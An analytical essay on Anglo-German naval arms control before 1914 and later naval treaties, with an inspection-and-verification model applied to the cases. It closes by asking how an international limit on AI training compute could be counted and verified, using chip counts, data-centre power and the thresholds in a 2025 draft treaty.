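Captain Wilfred Henderson was the last British naval attaché in Berlin before the war. He was reporting from there by October 1913 and served for less than a year. He had been secretary to the committee that planned HMS Dreadnought, so few officers could have learned more from visiting a shipyard. Seligmann (2024) writes in *The Calm before the Storm* that Tirpitz told Henderson he could inspect Germany's yards, but that Henderson, on the Admiralty's instructions, never did.

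Seligmann's summary gives no reason for the instruction, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is reciprocity. If Henderson had toured German yards as Tirpitz's guest, the Admiralty would have found it awkward to keep the German attaché out of British ones. The Admiralty reasoned similarly in 1932, when it opposed international inspection partly because inspectors might discover that British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. But that was almost twenty years later and concerned a general disarmament scheme.

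The Admiralty may also have felt less need to look. Henderson sent home no reports on the German threat, and he reported that a new Novelle was possible but later discounted it. The Admiralty may have remembered Watson, too, and not wanted another attaché involved in an arrangement the Foreign Office had not approved. These motives are compatible, and the memory of Watson would explain caution better than a complete refusal.

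### Why arms control is rare: Coe and Vaynman's model

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers the most developed theory of why states refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman ask why two rivals seldom agree on the outcome that an arms race would produce, which could in principle save them the expense of arming. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect it.

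In the basic model, one state may arm and another watches it. The two bargain over a disputed issue in repeated rounds.

1. The watching state makes an offer on the issue, or ends the bargaining with a costly step such as war or building more weapons of its own.
2. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to arm in secret. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success becomes known at once.
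4. If an attempt has not succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when the arming state is open to monitoring.

Under a deal, the watching state makes more generous offers for as long as it finds no cheating. Both gain because they avoid the cost of arming or fighting. Let *S* be that joint gain, and *G* the difference for the arming state between having the new weapons and being caught and punished. If one leaves out a small discount for future rounds, a deal can hold only when

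[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the largest reward available for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 60, and an attempt costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten. Cheating then brings an expected profit of 5, and the deal holds only if the watching state would detect an unfinished attempt at least 44% of the time. The two states need no inspectors if spies and newspapers can achieve that rate; otherwise, the arming state has to admit inspectors.

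But inspectors see more than they come to check. What they learn may help their own government win a war or an arms race, and beyond some point that government would gain more by using the knowledge than by keeping the deal. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, no deal is possible when the minimum access needed to deter cheating exceeds the maximum that the inspected state can safely allow. Without this trade-off, states in the model always reach a deal, however tempting it would be to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm, as Britain and Germany could.

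They support the theory with cases from after 1918. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him. That office was also responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programmes, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how Saddam was protected, while the United States was helping his opponents. The United States and the Soviet Union worked around a similar problem in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept such visits themselves. The two sides settled for narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

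### The model and the German shipyards

Coe and Vaynman's own evidence indicates that battleships were among the easiest weapons to limit without inspectors. In the same 1932 paper, the Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. The ships had been just as conspicuous before the war. The Admiralty had learned of the two early contracts within months, and it would very probably have discovered an illegal extra battleship long before Germany could finish it.

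Britain knew much less about other parts of German shipbuilding. The last column of the table lists what an inspector would probably have noticed along the way.

| What Britain wanted to know | What it could find out alone | What a visitor might also learn |
|---|---|---|
| How many large ships Germany had started | Nearly everything, within months | Little of value |
| How soon each ship would be ready | Not much; it underestimated building time by a year or more | Armour and internal layout |
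| How many guns and mountings Krupp had in store | Rough estimates from visits and nickel purchases | Gun designs and wartime reserves |

The trade-off could therefore have hindered an agreement to open workshops or reveal stocks. But it does not explain why the two governments failed to limit battleship numbers, because the model implies they could have policed such a limit from outside. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic quarrels over arms control are so bitter only because the trade-off is usually severe. In 1912 the trade-off on battleship numbers was mild, yet Tirpitz still opposed a limit.

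The invitation to Henderson also fits the basic model badly. In that model the state to be inspected is the one that resists, but here Germany offered access and Britain declined it. The extended version, in which both states arm, fits better, because the Admiralty may have valued its own secrets more than a view of Germany's. That explanation assumes Britain declined to avoid offering the same access in return, which Seligmann's account does not establish.

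### Did either side want inspection without a political agreement?

A competing explanation is that inspection failed because neither government valued it much as long as their political quarrel continued. Much of the evidence comes from Berlin. *Kiderlen's Policy in Anglo-German Naval Conversations, 1909-1912* (Bolen, 1949) concludes that the German foreign secretary hoped to use the naval talks to draw Britain away from France and Russia. After Haldane's visit, the emperor wanted Metternich to refuse all discussion of ships until Britain offered a political proposal that included neutrality. Germany also had less to gain from an exchange because it could follow the British debates in the newspapers.

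Writers on modern arms control describe the same behaviour. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* warns that a government that seems too eager for limits invites its rival to demand political concessions in return. The National Institute for Public Policy doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their political aims.

But the claim that neither side valued an exchange is too strong. Bethmann accepted one in the same speech in which he rejected limits, when no agreement on neutrality was in sight. Germany had a proposal pending in January 1912. Grey wanted an exchange for its own sake, and Tirpitz invited Henderson into the yards well after the political talks had failed. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* likewise finds that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones.

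The rival reading explains much better why there was no limit on ships. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state rewards restraint with a better offer in each round and can withdraw that offer after a violation. Germany wanted British neutrality in return, which Britain could not grant in stages.

The exchange itself probably failed for a more ordinary reason. Both governments thought it useful but not urgent, and they let it wait during a crisis, an election and a more ambitious negotiation. Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home can help rivals reach agreement, because some of them sign lightly monitored deals as a hedge, according to New Books Network's summary of her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Exchanging building figures would have been an easy hedge of this kind in January 1912, when nobody in London knew what the next Reichstag would look like, but Churchill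 advised waiting for the election result.

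## Naval limits after the mission: an informal ratio and two treaties

On 18 March 1912, the day Bethmann rejected the British neutrality formula, Churchill proposed another way to slow the naval race. He told the House of Commons that Britain would follow a fixed rule tying the number of ships it built to the number Germany built. The rule needed no treaty, promise of neutrality or inspectors, so its results help to show whether the political bargain or doubt about figures had been the greater obstacle in February. Two later treaties provide further evidence, because each combined naval limits with a different political arrangement.

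### Churchill's rule

Churchill thought the two-power standard was out of date because the main danger now came from a single navy, Germany's. Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912–13* records his announcement that Britain would instead keep 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany, a ratio of 16 to 10, as long as Germany kept to its existing Navy Law. He said that such a small margin was enough only because Britain had many good older battleships, and that the ratio would have to rise as they aged. Britain would lay down two ships for every one Germany added to its law.

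He gave the House the six-year figures he had sent Grey in January and added a case in which Germany built only two extra ships.

| German programme | German ships by year | British ships by year | Totals (German, British) | British lead |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Existing law | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 12, 21 | 9 |
| Two ships added | 2, 3, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 4, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 14, 25 | 11 |
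| Three ships added | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 | 15, 27 | 12 |

Churchill also told the Commons that navies at war should be compared by subtraction, not by percentages, because evenly matched fleets would destroy each other ship for ship. By that measure, every ship Germany added would leave it one ship further behind Britain.

This was deliberate. In a letter of 19 February, reprinted in *The World Crisis* (Churchill, 1923), Churchill told Admiral Fisher, by then retired, that nothing would dishearten Germany more than proof that its efforts would only put it further behind by 1920. Churchill thought the German navy had thrived on uncertainty about whether Britain would give up. Fisher disliked announcing any programme and wanted to wait until Germany had committed to a design, then quickly build something better. He changed his mind once he understood that Parliament would not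 write the programme into law, which left the Admiralty free to change designs and numbers.

Churchill had read the Novelle by then but could not say so, because the emperor had given Haldane the text in confidence. He therefore presented the German additions to the Commons as hypothetical. When Germany fixed dates for only two of its three extra battleships, the British plan fell from twenty-seven ships to twenty-five. Churchill later called the German concession a tangible result of the Haldane mission.

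### The naval holiday

In the same speech, Churchill invited Germany to join Britain in starting no capital ships for a year. He expected Germany to start three in 1913 and Britain five. If Germany started none, Britain would start none either, and Germany would save between £6 million and £7 million. The offer was conditional, unlike the training delays that some AI companies have announced unilaterally. Britain risked little, because it normally waited for Germany to start its ships first. Germany would have gained a little by Churchill's method of subtraction, since Britain's planned lead over the six years would have shrunk from eleven ships to nine.

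The emperor replied through Cassel that such arrangements were possible only between allies. His government gave no official answer that year. Churchill repeated the offer in March 1913 and again that October in Manchester, where he proposed that Britain drop four ships and Germany two (Maurer 2014). Bethmann told the Reichstag that he was still waiting for a formal proposal, while his diplomats privately asked London to stop talking about the offer. In February 1914 Tirpitz said that Germany would refuse even a formal offer.

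Berlin's main objection was political. In August 1912 the German ambassador had told Grey that once the two countries were on thoroughly good terms, they would see the competition was absurd. Churchill's plan reversed that order by asking Germany to stop building first. The emperor also resented any foreign influence over the size of his fleet, and Tirpitz believed that Britain was trying to turn Germans against the navy. Tirpitz had some reason to worry, as he complained in the spring of 1913 that heavy defence spending and a general wish for an understanding with Britain had made the Reichstag less hostile to a naval holiday.

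The Navy Law was another obstacle. It let Britain see German plans years ahead, but it also made it hard for Germany to skip a year of shipbuilding. *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914* (Langhorne, 1971) quotes a November 1913 report by Captain Henderson, the British attaché in Berlin. Henderson thought the German government might have liked to spend the savings on a new insurance scheme. But the public had come to believe that Germany needed a fleet of a certain size by a date fixed in law, and he called going back on this "practically a constitutional impossibility".

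Many people in Britain also disliked the holiday. Arthur Lee, the Conservative naval spokesman, thought the practical obstacles were almost impossible to overcome. Crowe, at the Foreign Office, thought it dangerous to negotiate with such an unscrupulous opponent, and George V agreed with the emperor that Churchill should drop the subject. Churchill persisted partly for the same domestic reason as in January, to make it easier to get money for ships. In May 1914 he admitted to Grey and Asquith that he expected no agreement. The German suspicion of a political manoeuvre was therefore partly fair, though Maurer believes Churchill sincerely wanted a halt.

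Inspection came up only at the end, when Churchill hoped to meet Tirpitz at the Kiel regatta in the summer of 1914 and drew up a four-point agenda: the holiday, a limit on the size of ships, less concentration of the fleets in home waters, and mutual inspection. He thought inspection would do much to end the spying that kept suspicion alive. His proposal is hard to reconcile with the Admiralty's instruction to Henderson to stay out of German shipyards, and it makes it less likely that the Admiralty's leaders objected to every form of inspection. Grey and Asquith stopped the visit, and Grey suggested that the naval attachés should talk first.

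Distrust of declared figures therefore had little to do with the failure of the naval holiday. Each country could have seen whether the other had laid down a battleship, and the German government did not cite the risk of secret British construction as a reason for refusing.

### Did the Canadian ships count?

Tirpitz was more willing to compromise on the ratio than on the holiday. In early February 1913 he told the Reichstag's budget committee that Germany could accept a British superiority of 16 to 10 in battleships. According to Langhorne, the British Foreign Office reacted much as it had to a friendly German article a month earlier, which Crowe saw as another attempt to separate Britain from France and Russia.

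According to Hansard's *Mr. Churchill's Statement*, Churchill told the Commons in March that one could argue from Tirpitz's words that Germany should start no more ships until Britain did. But he thought that demanding this through diplomats would only bring a refusal and a quarrel. So each government let the ratio stand without signing anything or agreeing on which ships it covered.

The main dispute was over ships that other parts of the British Empire would pay for. The Federated Malay States had given one battleship, the *Malaya*, and the Canadian government proposed to pay for three more. Churchill said all four would be additional to the twenty-five British ships in his programme, because the donors had given them on that condition. He argued that if Britain had counted them towards its own total, the colonies would have saved British taxpayers money without strengthening the navy.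 He planned to base them at Gibraltar with HMS *New Zealand*, as an imperial squadron that could go anywhere in the empire.

Germany had good reason to object. The squadron could reach the English Channel from Gibraltar within days, and the Admiralty would hardly have kept five fast battleships away from the main fleet in a war. The four gifts would have brought the programme to twenty-nine ships against Germany's fourteen, more than two to one.

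Churchill's figures in that speech show that the comparison between the two fleets depended heavily on how the ships were counted. He listed the dreadnoughts built and under construction in both countries, and said which ones could be included or left out.

| British ships included | British total | German total | British ships per ten German |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dreadnoughts paid for by Britain | 34 | 23 | 14.8 |
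| Also the battle cruisers Australia and New Zealand | 36 | 23 | 15.7 |
| Also the two Lord Nelsons, slightly earlier ships | 38 | 23 | 16.5 |
| Also the Malaya | 39 | 23 | 17.0 |
| Also the three Canadian ships | 42 | 23 | 18.3 |

An honest official could have reported a British superiority of less than 50 percent or more than 80 percent, depending on how he counted. Churchill used this flexibility himself. In June 1912 an MP named Ashley complained that Britain had provided for only thirty armoured ships since 1906, compared with Germany's twenty-four. Churchill answered that Ashley had left out the New Zealand and the Australian ships (Hansard 1912). He was therefore willing to count imperial ships when a critic thought the navy too small, but he set new ones apart when Germany might object to its size. He did promise that a holiday in 1914 would cover the whole empire.

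Canada's Senate then defeated the bill to pay for the three ships (International Churchill Society, 2015). The dispute continued because a statement by Churchill in June 1913 left it unclear whether Britain would build three replacements. The German chancellor and foreign secretary both protested. An inspector could not have resolved this disagreement, because both governments knew how many ships there were but had never agreed on which ones counted toward the ratio.

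### How far the rule restrained the race

Maurer (1992), in *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914*, argues that the rule worked. He compares the race after 1912 to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both compete than if neither does. If the game is repeated, one way to avoid this outcome is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Maurer describes Churchill's policy as a modified version of tit-for-tat and finds that both governments came to see a benefit in restraining their battleship programmes.

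Unlike simple copying, the policy committed Britain to answer German additions at twice the rate, and Britain announced this before Germany moved. A German minister could therefore work out in advance that a new ship would gain his country nothing. The published Navy Law and the public debates in Parliament gave both sides the information they needed, and Britain could carry out its threat without anyone's consent.

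The number of ships did stabilize. Germany passed no further Novelle before the war, although the Admiralty received intelligence in late 1912 that one was coming. Captain Watson, Henderson's predecessor as attaché, thought that British resolve had discredited the campaign for a larger German fleet. Seligmann (2024), in *Britannia Victorious?*, finds several reports in which Watson described Tirpitz and his supporters as losing influence. But in June 1912, weeks after the new law passed, Watson reported that the German Navy League was already asking for more cruisers and about 5,000 more men.

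Germany had other reasons to hold back. 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race* stresses the difficulty of raising new taxes and the growing number of critics, inside and outside the government, who demanded that Germany put its army first again. Adolf Wermuth, the treasury secretary, resigned in 1912 over the increase in naval spending, and his successor resisted the navy just as firmly. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party in the Reichstag that January. All these pressures existed before Churchill's rule could have had much effect.

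The best evidence that the rule had some effect of its own comes from Tirpitz. Maurer reports that by the spring of 1914 Tirpitz had concluded that more battleships would be counterproductive, because they would help Churchill keep Britain ahead. The emperor still wanted them. Tirpitz instead asked for another 150 to 200 million marks to make the existing fleet readier for a sudden attack, which Bethmann resisted on diplomatic and financial grounds. Shortage of money was probably the main obstacle to another Novelle, but the rule weakened the case for spending the available money on battleships.

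"Restraint" also applies only in a narrow sense. Both countries kept to large programmes they had already announced, and neither cancelled a ship in response to the other. Keeping the number of ships steady did not save money either. Churchill calculated in March 1913 that Britain would have slightly less dreadnought construction to pay for that year than the year before, which should have saved £1.2 million. The naval estimates still reached £46.3 million, because ships and guns were larger, crews were bigger and better paid, and the navy was adopting oil fuel, aircraft and wireless. Churchill also reserved the right to spend the money for a promised battleship on another kind of warship.

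The rule also did not cover how many ships were ready to fight, which was the part of the Novelle that had most alarmed the British. Britain answered Germany's third squadron by reorganising its own fleet. By Churchill's count, forty-nine battleships could then fight without calling up reservists, up from thirty-three. Many of the crews came from the Mediterranean, where France now concentrated its own fleet. Churchill warned Grey and Asquith in August 1912 that France might one day say it had left its northern coast undefended because of arrangements with Britain. The naval competition was drawing Britain closer to France even as the number of new battleships steadied.

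This helps explain why Maurer finds that the informal understanding did not significantly improve relations. Each side also explained the calmer mood in the way it preferred. Tirpitz believed that his fleet had made the British more respectful. Churchill thought the British were calm because they had stopped arguing over whether Germany was a threat and had decided to outbuild it. If both believed their own policy had worked, neither had much reason to change it.

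### The Washington treaty of 1922

After the war, three of the victors, the United States, Britain and Japan, entered a new naval race, with each building or planning very large battleships. The American government invited Britain, Japan, France and Italy to a November 1921 conference in Washington. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened it by proposing that the three largest navies scrap sixty-six capital ships, built or unfinished, totaling nearly 1.9 million tons. The five powers signed a treaty the following February.

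The Washington Naval Treaty limited the tonnage of capital ships, which avoided Churchill's problem of counting old and new ships as equal units. Once they had replaced their older ships, the United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) gives the usual ratio of 5:3:1.75, although 175,000 tons is 1.67 on that scale. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the powers also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years, compared with the one-year holiday Churchill had proposed. The British total covered the whole empire, which settled the question the Canadian ships had raised.

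The treaty specified what a navy had to remove or destroy before a ship counted as scrapped, and set deadlines for the work. Each government also had to tell the others when it authorised, laid down and completed a replacement ship, and give the ship's displacement and main dimensions. Grey had proposed a similar exchange of information in 1909. The treaty did not provide for inspectors in shipyards, and governments otherwise relied on attachés, published budgets and the visibility of battleships.

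These methods worked well for the number of capital ships and less well for the weight of smaller ones, because an outsider can count a ship's guns from a distance but can hardly weigh it. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and both Italy and Japan built cruisers well over the weight limit. The British confirmed one Italian breach by luck in 1936, when the cruiser Gorizia put into Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion and dockyard staff could estimate its true displacement.

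The bigger problem was that navies could compete lawfully in whatever the treaty left open. They built large cruisers up to the permitted size, and *The Naval Arms Race Between the World Wars* describes a minor race in destroyers and other small vessels. The London treaty of 1930 then capped the smaller classes for Britain, the United States and Japan. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, concludes that limits usually move competition elsewhere without ending it. Costlow was writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, which is generally sceptical of arms control, but the cruisers support this conclusion. The earlier treaty may still have been useful, because a cruiser cost much less than a battleship.

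The naval treaty was possible more because of politics than because of inspection. The Washington conference also produced a Four-Power Treaty, in which the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's Pacific possessions and to consult in a dispute. It replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, which Americans disliked. In a Nine-Power Treaty, the signatories promised to respect China's independence, and the naval treaty itself barred new fortifications on many Pacific islands. In *Sunken Treaties*, Goldman distinguishes arms control that tries to resolve political conflicts from arms control that only sets technical limits, and the Washington settlement belongs to the first kind.

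At Washington, Britain gave up its alliance with Japan, the kind of loss it had feared in 1912. But Japan joined the treaty that replaced the alliance, and the United States, the power Britain most wanted to satisfy, did not ask for a promise of neutrality. France and Russia could not have had a comparable place in the 1912 bargain, because Germany's aim was to separate Britain from them.

The naval limits ended soon after the political settlement broke down. Japan seized Manchuria from China in 1931, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty, which expired two years later. Japan wanted equality with the United States and Britain, and had concluded that a fixed lower limit no longer suited its aims. Its decision to leave mattered much more than the cruiser breaches.

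### The Anglo-German agreement of 1935

Britain and Germany signed a naval agreement in June 1935, twenty-three years after Haldane's visit. The Treaty of Versailles had reduced Germany to a few old battleships and forbidden it submarines. Hitler was already breaking the treaty when he offered to limit his navy permanently to 35 percent of British tonnage. The talks in London lasted two weeks. Joachim von Ribbentrop, who led the German delegation, began by demanding that Britain accept the ratio as unalterable. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, walked out, but the Cabinet accepted the demand the next day.

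The ratio applied to each class of ship separately. Germany could have 45 percent of Britain's submarine tonnage, or in certain circumstances as much as Britain. The Admiralty thought this a good bargain. It did not expect Germany to reach 35 percent before 1942. By requiring Germany to build a fleet with the same balance of ships as Britain's, the Admiralty also steered it away from the raiders and submarines that the Admiralty feared more than battleships.

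Germany cheated on the size of its ships. It declared the battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau at 26,000 tons each and the Bismarck and Tirpitz at 35,000. *Psychology and Reasoning in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935–1939* (Hoerber, 2009) lists their true displacements as about 31,800 tons each for the Scharnhorst and Gneisenau, 41,700 for the Bismarck and 42,900 for the Tirpitz. Three smaller armoured ships also exceeded their official 10,000 tons each.

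These understatements affected the ratio as well as the limits on individual ships. If Britain had 525,000 tons of capital ships, as Hoerber assumes, Germany could have 183,750. The nine German ships on Hoerber's list total about 178,000 tons at their declared weights, or 34 percent of the British total, which is just inside the limit, but 210,482 tons, or 40 percent, at their true weights. Germany did not exceed the limit while the agreement lasted, because it did not complete the Bismarck and Tirpitz until the war, but it could present its plans as lawful only because the declared figures were false.

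An inspector who measured the hulls could have exposed this, but the Admiralty accepted the German figures for the Bismarck. In 1909 it had made the opposite mistake, disbelieving a German forecast that proved accurate. The 1935 agreement is therefore the clearest case in this history for better verification.

The false figures did not end the agreement. The two governments had signed it with incompatible political expectations. Hoerber argues that Britain wanted to bring Germany back among the European powers as an equal and limit armaments by treaty, while Hitler saw a first step towards an alliance. Bethmann had openly asked for British neutrality in return for limits on the German fleet, and Britain had refused. Hitler accepted the limits first and assumed that Britain would leave him free to act on the Continent. In September 1938 he warned Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister,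 that the agreement would lose its basis if Britain might fight Germany in a European war.

Britain guaranteed Poland's independence on 31 March 1939, and Hitler denounced the naval agreement on 28 April. By then he had given priority to a new fleet large enough to break the ratio, and Germany had begun to withhold information about its shipbuilding. Chamberlain told his Cabinet that Britain had never promised Hitler a free hand in eastern Europe. For four years, the technical agreement had let both sides avoid the question that wrecked the 1912 talks.

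### When arms limits succeed

Lamberth and Scharre survey attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties, and find that success depends first on whether states want a limit. States resist giving up weapons of high military value, however terrible their effects. This is why most states have renounced chemical weapons but the nuclear powers have kept nuclear ones. Governments did accept limits on battleships, which they considered the most valuable weapons of their time, but those limits left each major power with a fleet it thought adequate. The American-Soviet treaties in the survey likewise restricted the number of weapons without abolishing them.

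They also find that legal form matters little, since governments have broken binding treaties and kept unwritten understandings. States usually hold back because of reciprocity, the fear that a rival will respond in kind. They cite a study by James Morrow of forty-eight wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Churchill's rule fits this finding. It had no legal force, but Germany could see what Britain would do and had every reason to believe it. The 1935 agreement was legally binding, but it deterred violations much less because Britain could not retaliate against breaches it had not noticed.

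Lamberth and Scharre treat verification as essential to an agreement's long-term success, and the example of the German battleships supports their view. But verification could not have supplied what was missing in 1912 or 1939. Japan gave proper notice before leaving the Washington system, and Hitler announced Germany's withdrawal from its naval agreement with Britain in a speech.

*Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I: Lessons for Today?* (Maurer 1997) gives the strongest version of the political explanation. Britain wanted to remove a threat and Germany wanted a fleet with which to coerce Britain, so Maurer concludes that they could have agreed to curb the race only by first settling their political and security conflicts. His earlier article shows the two countries restraining their programmes without such a settlement. The two findings are compatible if one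 separates a negotiated reduction, which Germany refused without political concessions, from a tacit ceiling, which required Germany to give up only what it could no longer afford. Still, the difference between them is a reason to be wary of drawing a single rule from this race.

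## What a limit on AI training would count

Britain and Germany agreed on what a battleship was, though they argued over whether the *Malaya* and the Canadian ships belonged in the total. Governments that wanted to limit AI training would first have to decide what to count. They could limit the operations in a single training run, the chips a country owns, the power its data centres can draw, or the abilities of the finished models.

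| Unit | Who can observe it | How early | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | The developer, and anyone it gives its records to | Beforehand if the developer reports its plans, otherwise during or after the run | Better algorithms, computation after training, copying from stronger models |
| Chips owned | Makers and buyers exactly, outsiders roughly | At delivery, before the chips are running | What the chips do; smuggled and rented chips |
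| Data-centre power | Anyone with satellite images | A year or more before a site opens | Small sites, the efficiency of the chips, what they do |
| Measured capability | The developer and its testers, then the public | During or after training | Abilities the tests do not cover |

The size of a training run is the unit closest to what advocates want to control, but a foreign government would find it hard to see. Power use is much easier to see, but the same number of megawatts can support very different amounts of computing.

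### The arithmetic of a training run

Training compute is the product of four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *P* × *U* × *T*

*N* is the number of chips, *P* is the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, and *T* is the length of the run in seconds. *U* is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

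Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40 percent utilisation. The chips perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the example is close to the scale of a frontier model, although some developers do not publish their figures.

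A foreign analyst who knew the type of chip might have only rough ranges for the other three numbers.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chips | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Duration in days | 60 | 90 | 180 |
| Training compute in FLOP | 5.2 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |

The high estimate is about 22 times the low one. The error would usually be smaller, because the analyst would reach either extreme only by getting all three numbers wrong in the same direction. But even a perfect count of the chips would leave a 7.5-fold range, because utilisation and duration appear only in the developer's records. The Admiralty had a similar problem in 1909, when it knew roughly when Germany had started building its ships but misjudged how long they took.

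The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as one operation. Chips can work with numbers stored in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8 bits, and a typical AI chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit could therefore roughly double its FLOP without using more chips or training for longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty, would count the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the actual number of operations.

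### The thresholds in the 2025 draft treaty

The draft sets three limits in FLOP and one on hardware, which it measures in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

| Limit | Level | Rule |
|---|---:|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No new training run may exceed it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | No further training run on an existing model may exceed it |
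| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in declared, monitored sites |

The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit training compute as a stand-in. They set a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. It is slightly below what some leading open models of 2025 used, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They left this gap to allow for better algorithms.

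The post-training limit covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty could not recall the downloaded copies, but it could forbid anyone to improve them with a lot more training.

The drafters chose 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for monitoring because models of that size have so far seemed harmless and a hobbyist would be unlikely to reach it by accident. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The hardware limit therefore helps enforce the training limits by making an illegal run on undeclared chips very slow.

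The 100,000 chips in the example above would be much faster, passing the Monitored Threshold in about four minutes and the Strict Threshold in seven hours. Britain had years to notice an extra German battleship, but inspectors could not wait for a suspicious training run to begin. The draft therefore requires developers to submit their code, data and estimated compute in advance.

The low ceiling also makes small violations harder to find. About 320 of the same chips, running at 40 percent utilisation, could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. According to the draft's commentary, governments should be able to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but it is unclear how easily they could find sites with 1,000, and sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A higher ceiling would be easier to enforce because a violator would need a larger site, but it would permit more capable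 models.

The draft applies its limits to each run separately, so a developer might also get around them by improving one model through a series of runs that are each below the limit. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from inspectors, who could refuse it, but the treaty would be clearer if it said when successive runs count as one.

### Estimating chips and power from outside

Researchers can already make a rough count of the world's AI chips without a treaty. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines company accounts, disclosures, analysts' estimates, prices and press reports to estimate how many chips the main designers have sold. It converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit operations. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023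 it had grown roughly sixfold.

Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in these estimates span a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction. The group is most confident about Nvidia, which reports relevant revenue, and least confident about Amazon's own chips. It has no revenue model for Huawei, the main Chinese designer it tracks, and warns in *AI chip production* against taking its Huawei ranges too literally. The estimates are therefore weak for China, whose chips Washington would most want to count.

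The number of chips is also a poor guide to their total computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments of Google's TPU chips through its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were faster. If that estimate has the usual margin of error, the true figure could be as high as 3 million, a difference roughly equal to the computing power of one of the world's biggest data centres.

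A sales count includes chips that are not yet installed and does not show how the installed ones are used. Many of those have nothing to do with frontier models, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a "Know Your Customer" rule, requiring suppliers to verify their customers' identities.

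Data centres are easier to watch because they need large buildings and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses satellite images, building permits and company statements. When analysts know the number and type of chips, they multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise they estimate power from the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. About 80 percent of the estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

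The largest site in November was New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use. Its estimated capacity was about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. New Carlisle's true capacity could easily be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so its lead over the next two sites is well within the margin of error. The table adds two Huawei sites in China, and estimates of computing power from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* and *Colossus 2* (2026).

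| Site | Power for computing, megawatts | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 | 53,000 | 270 |
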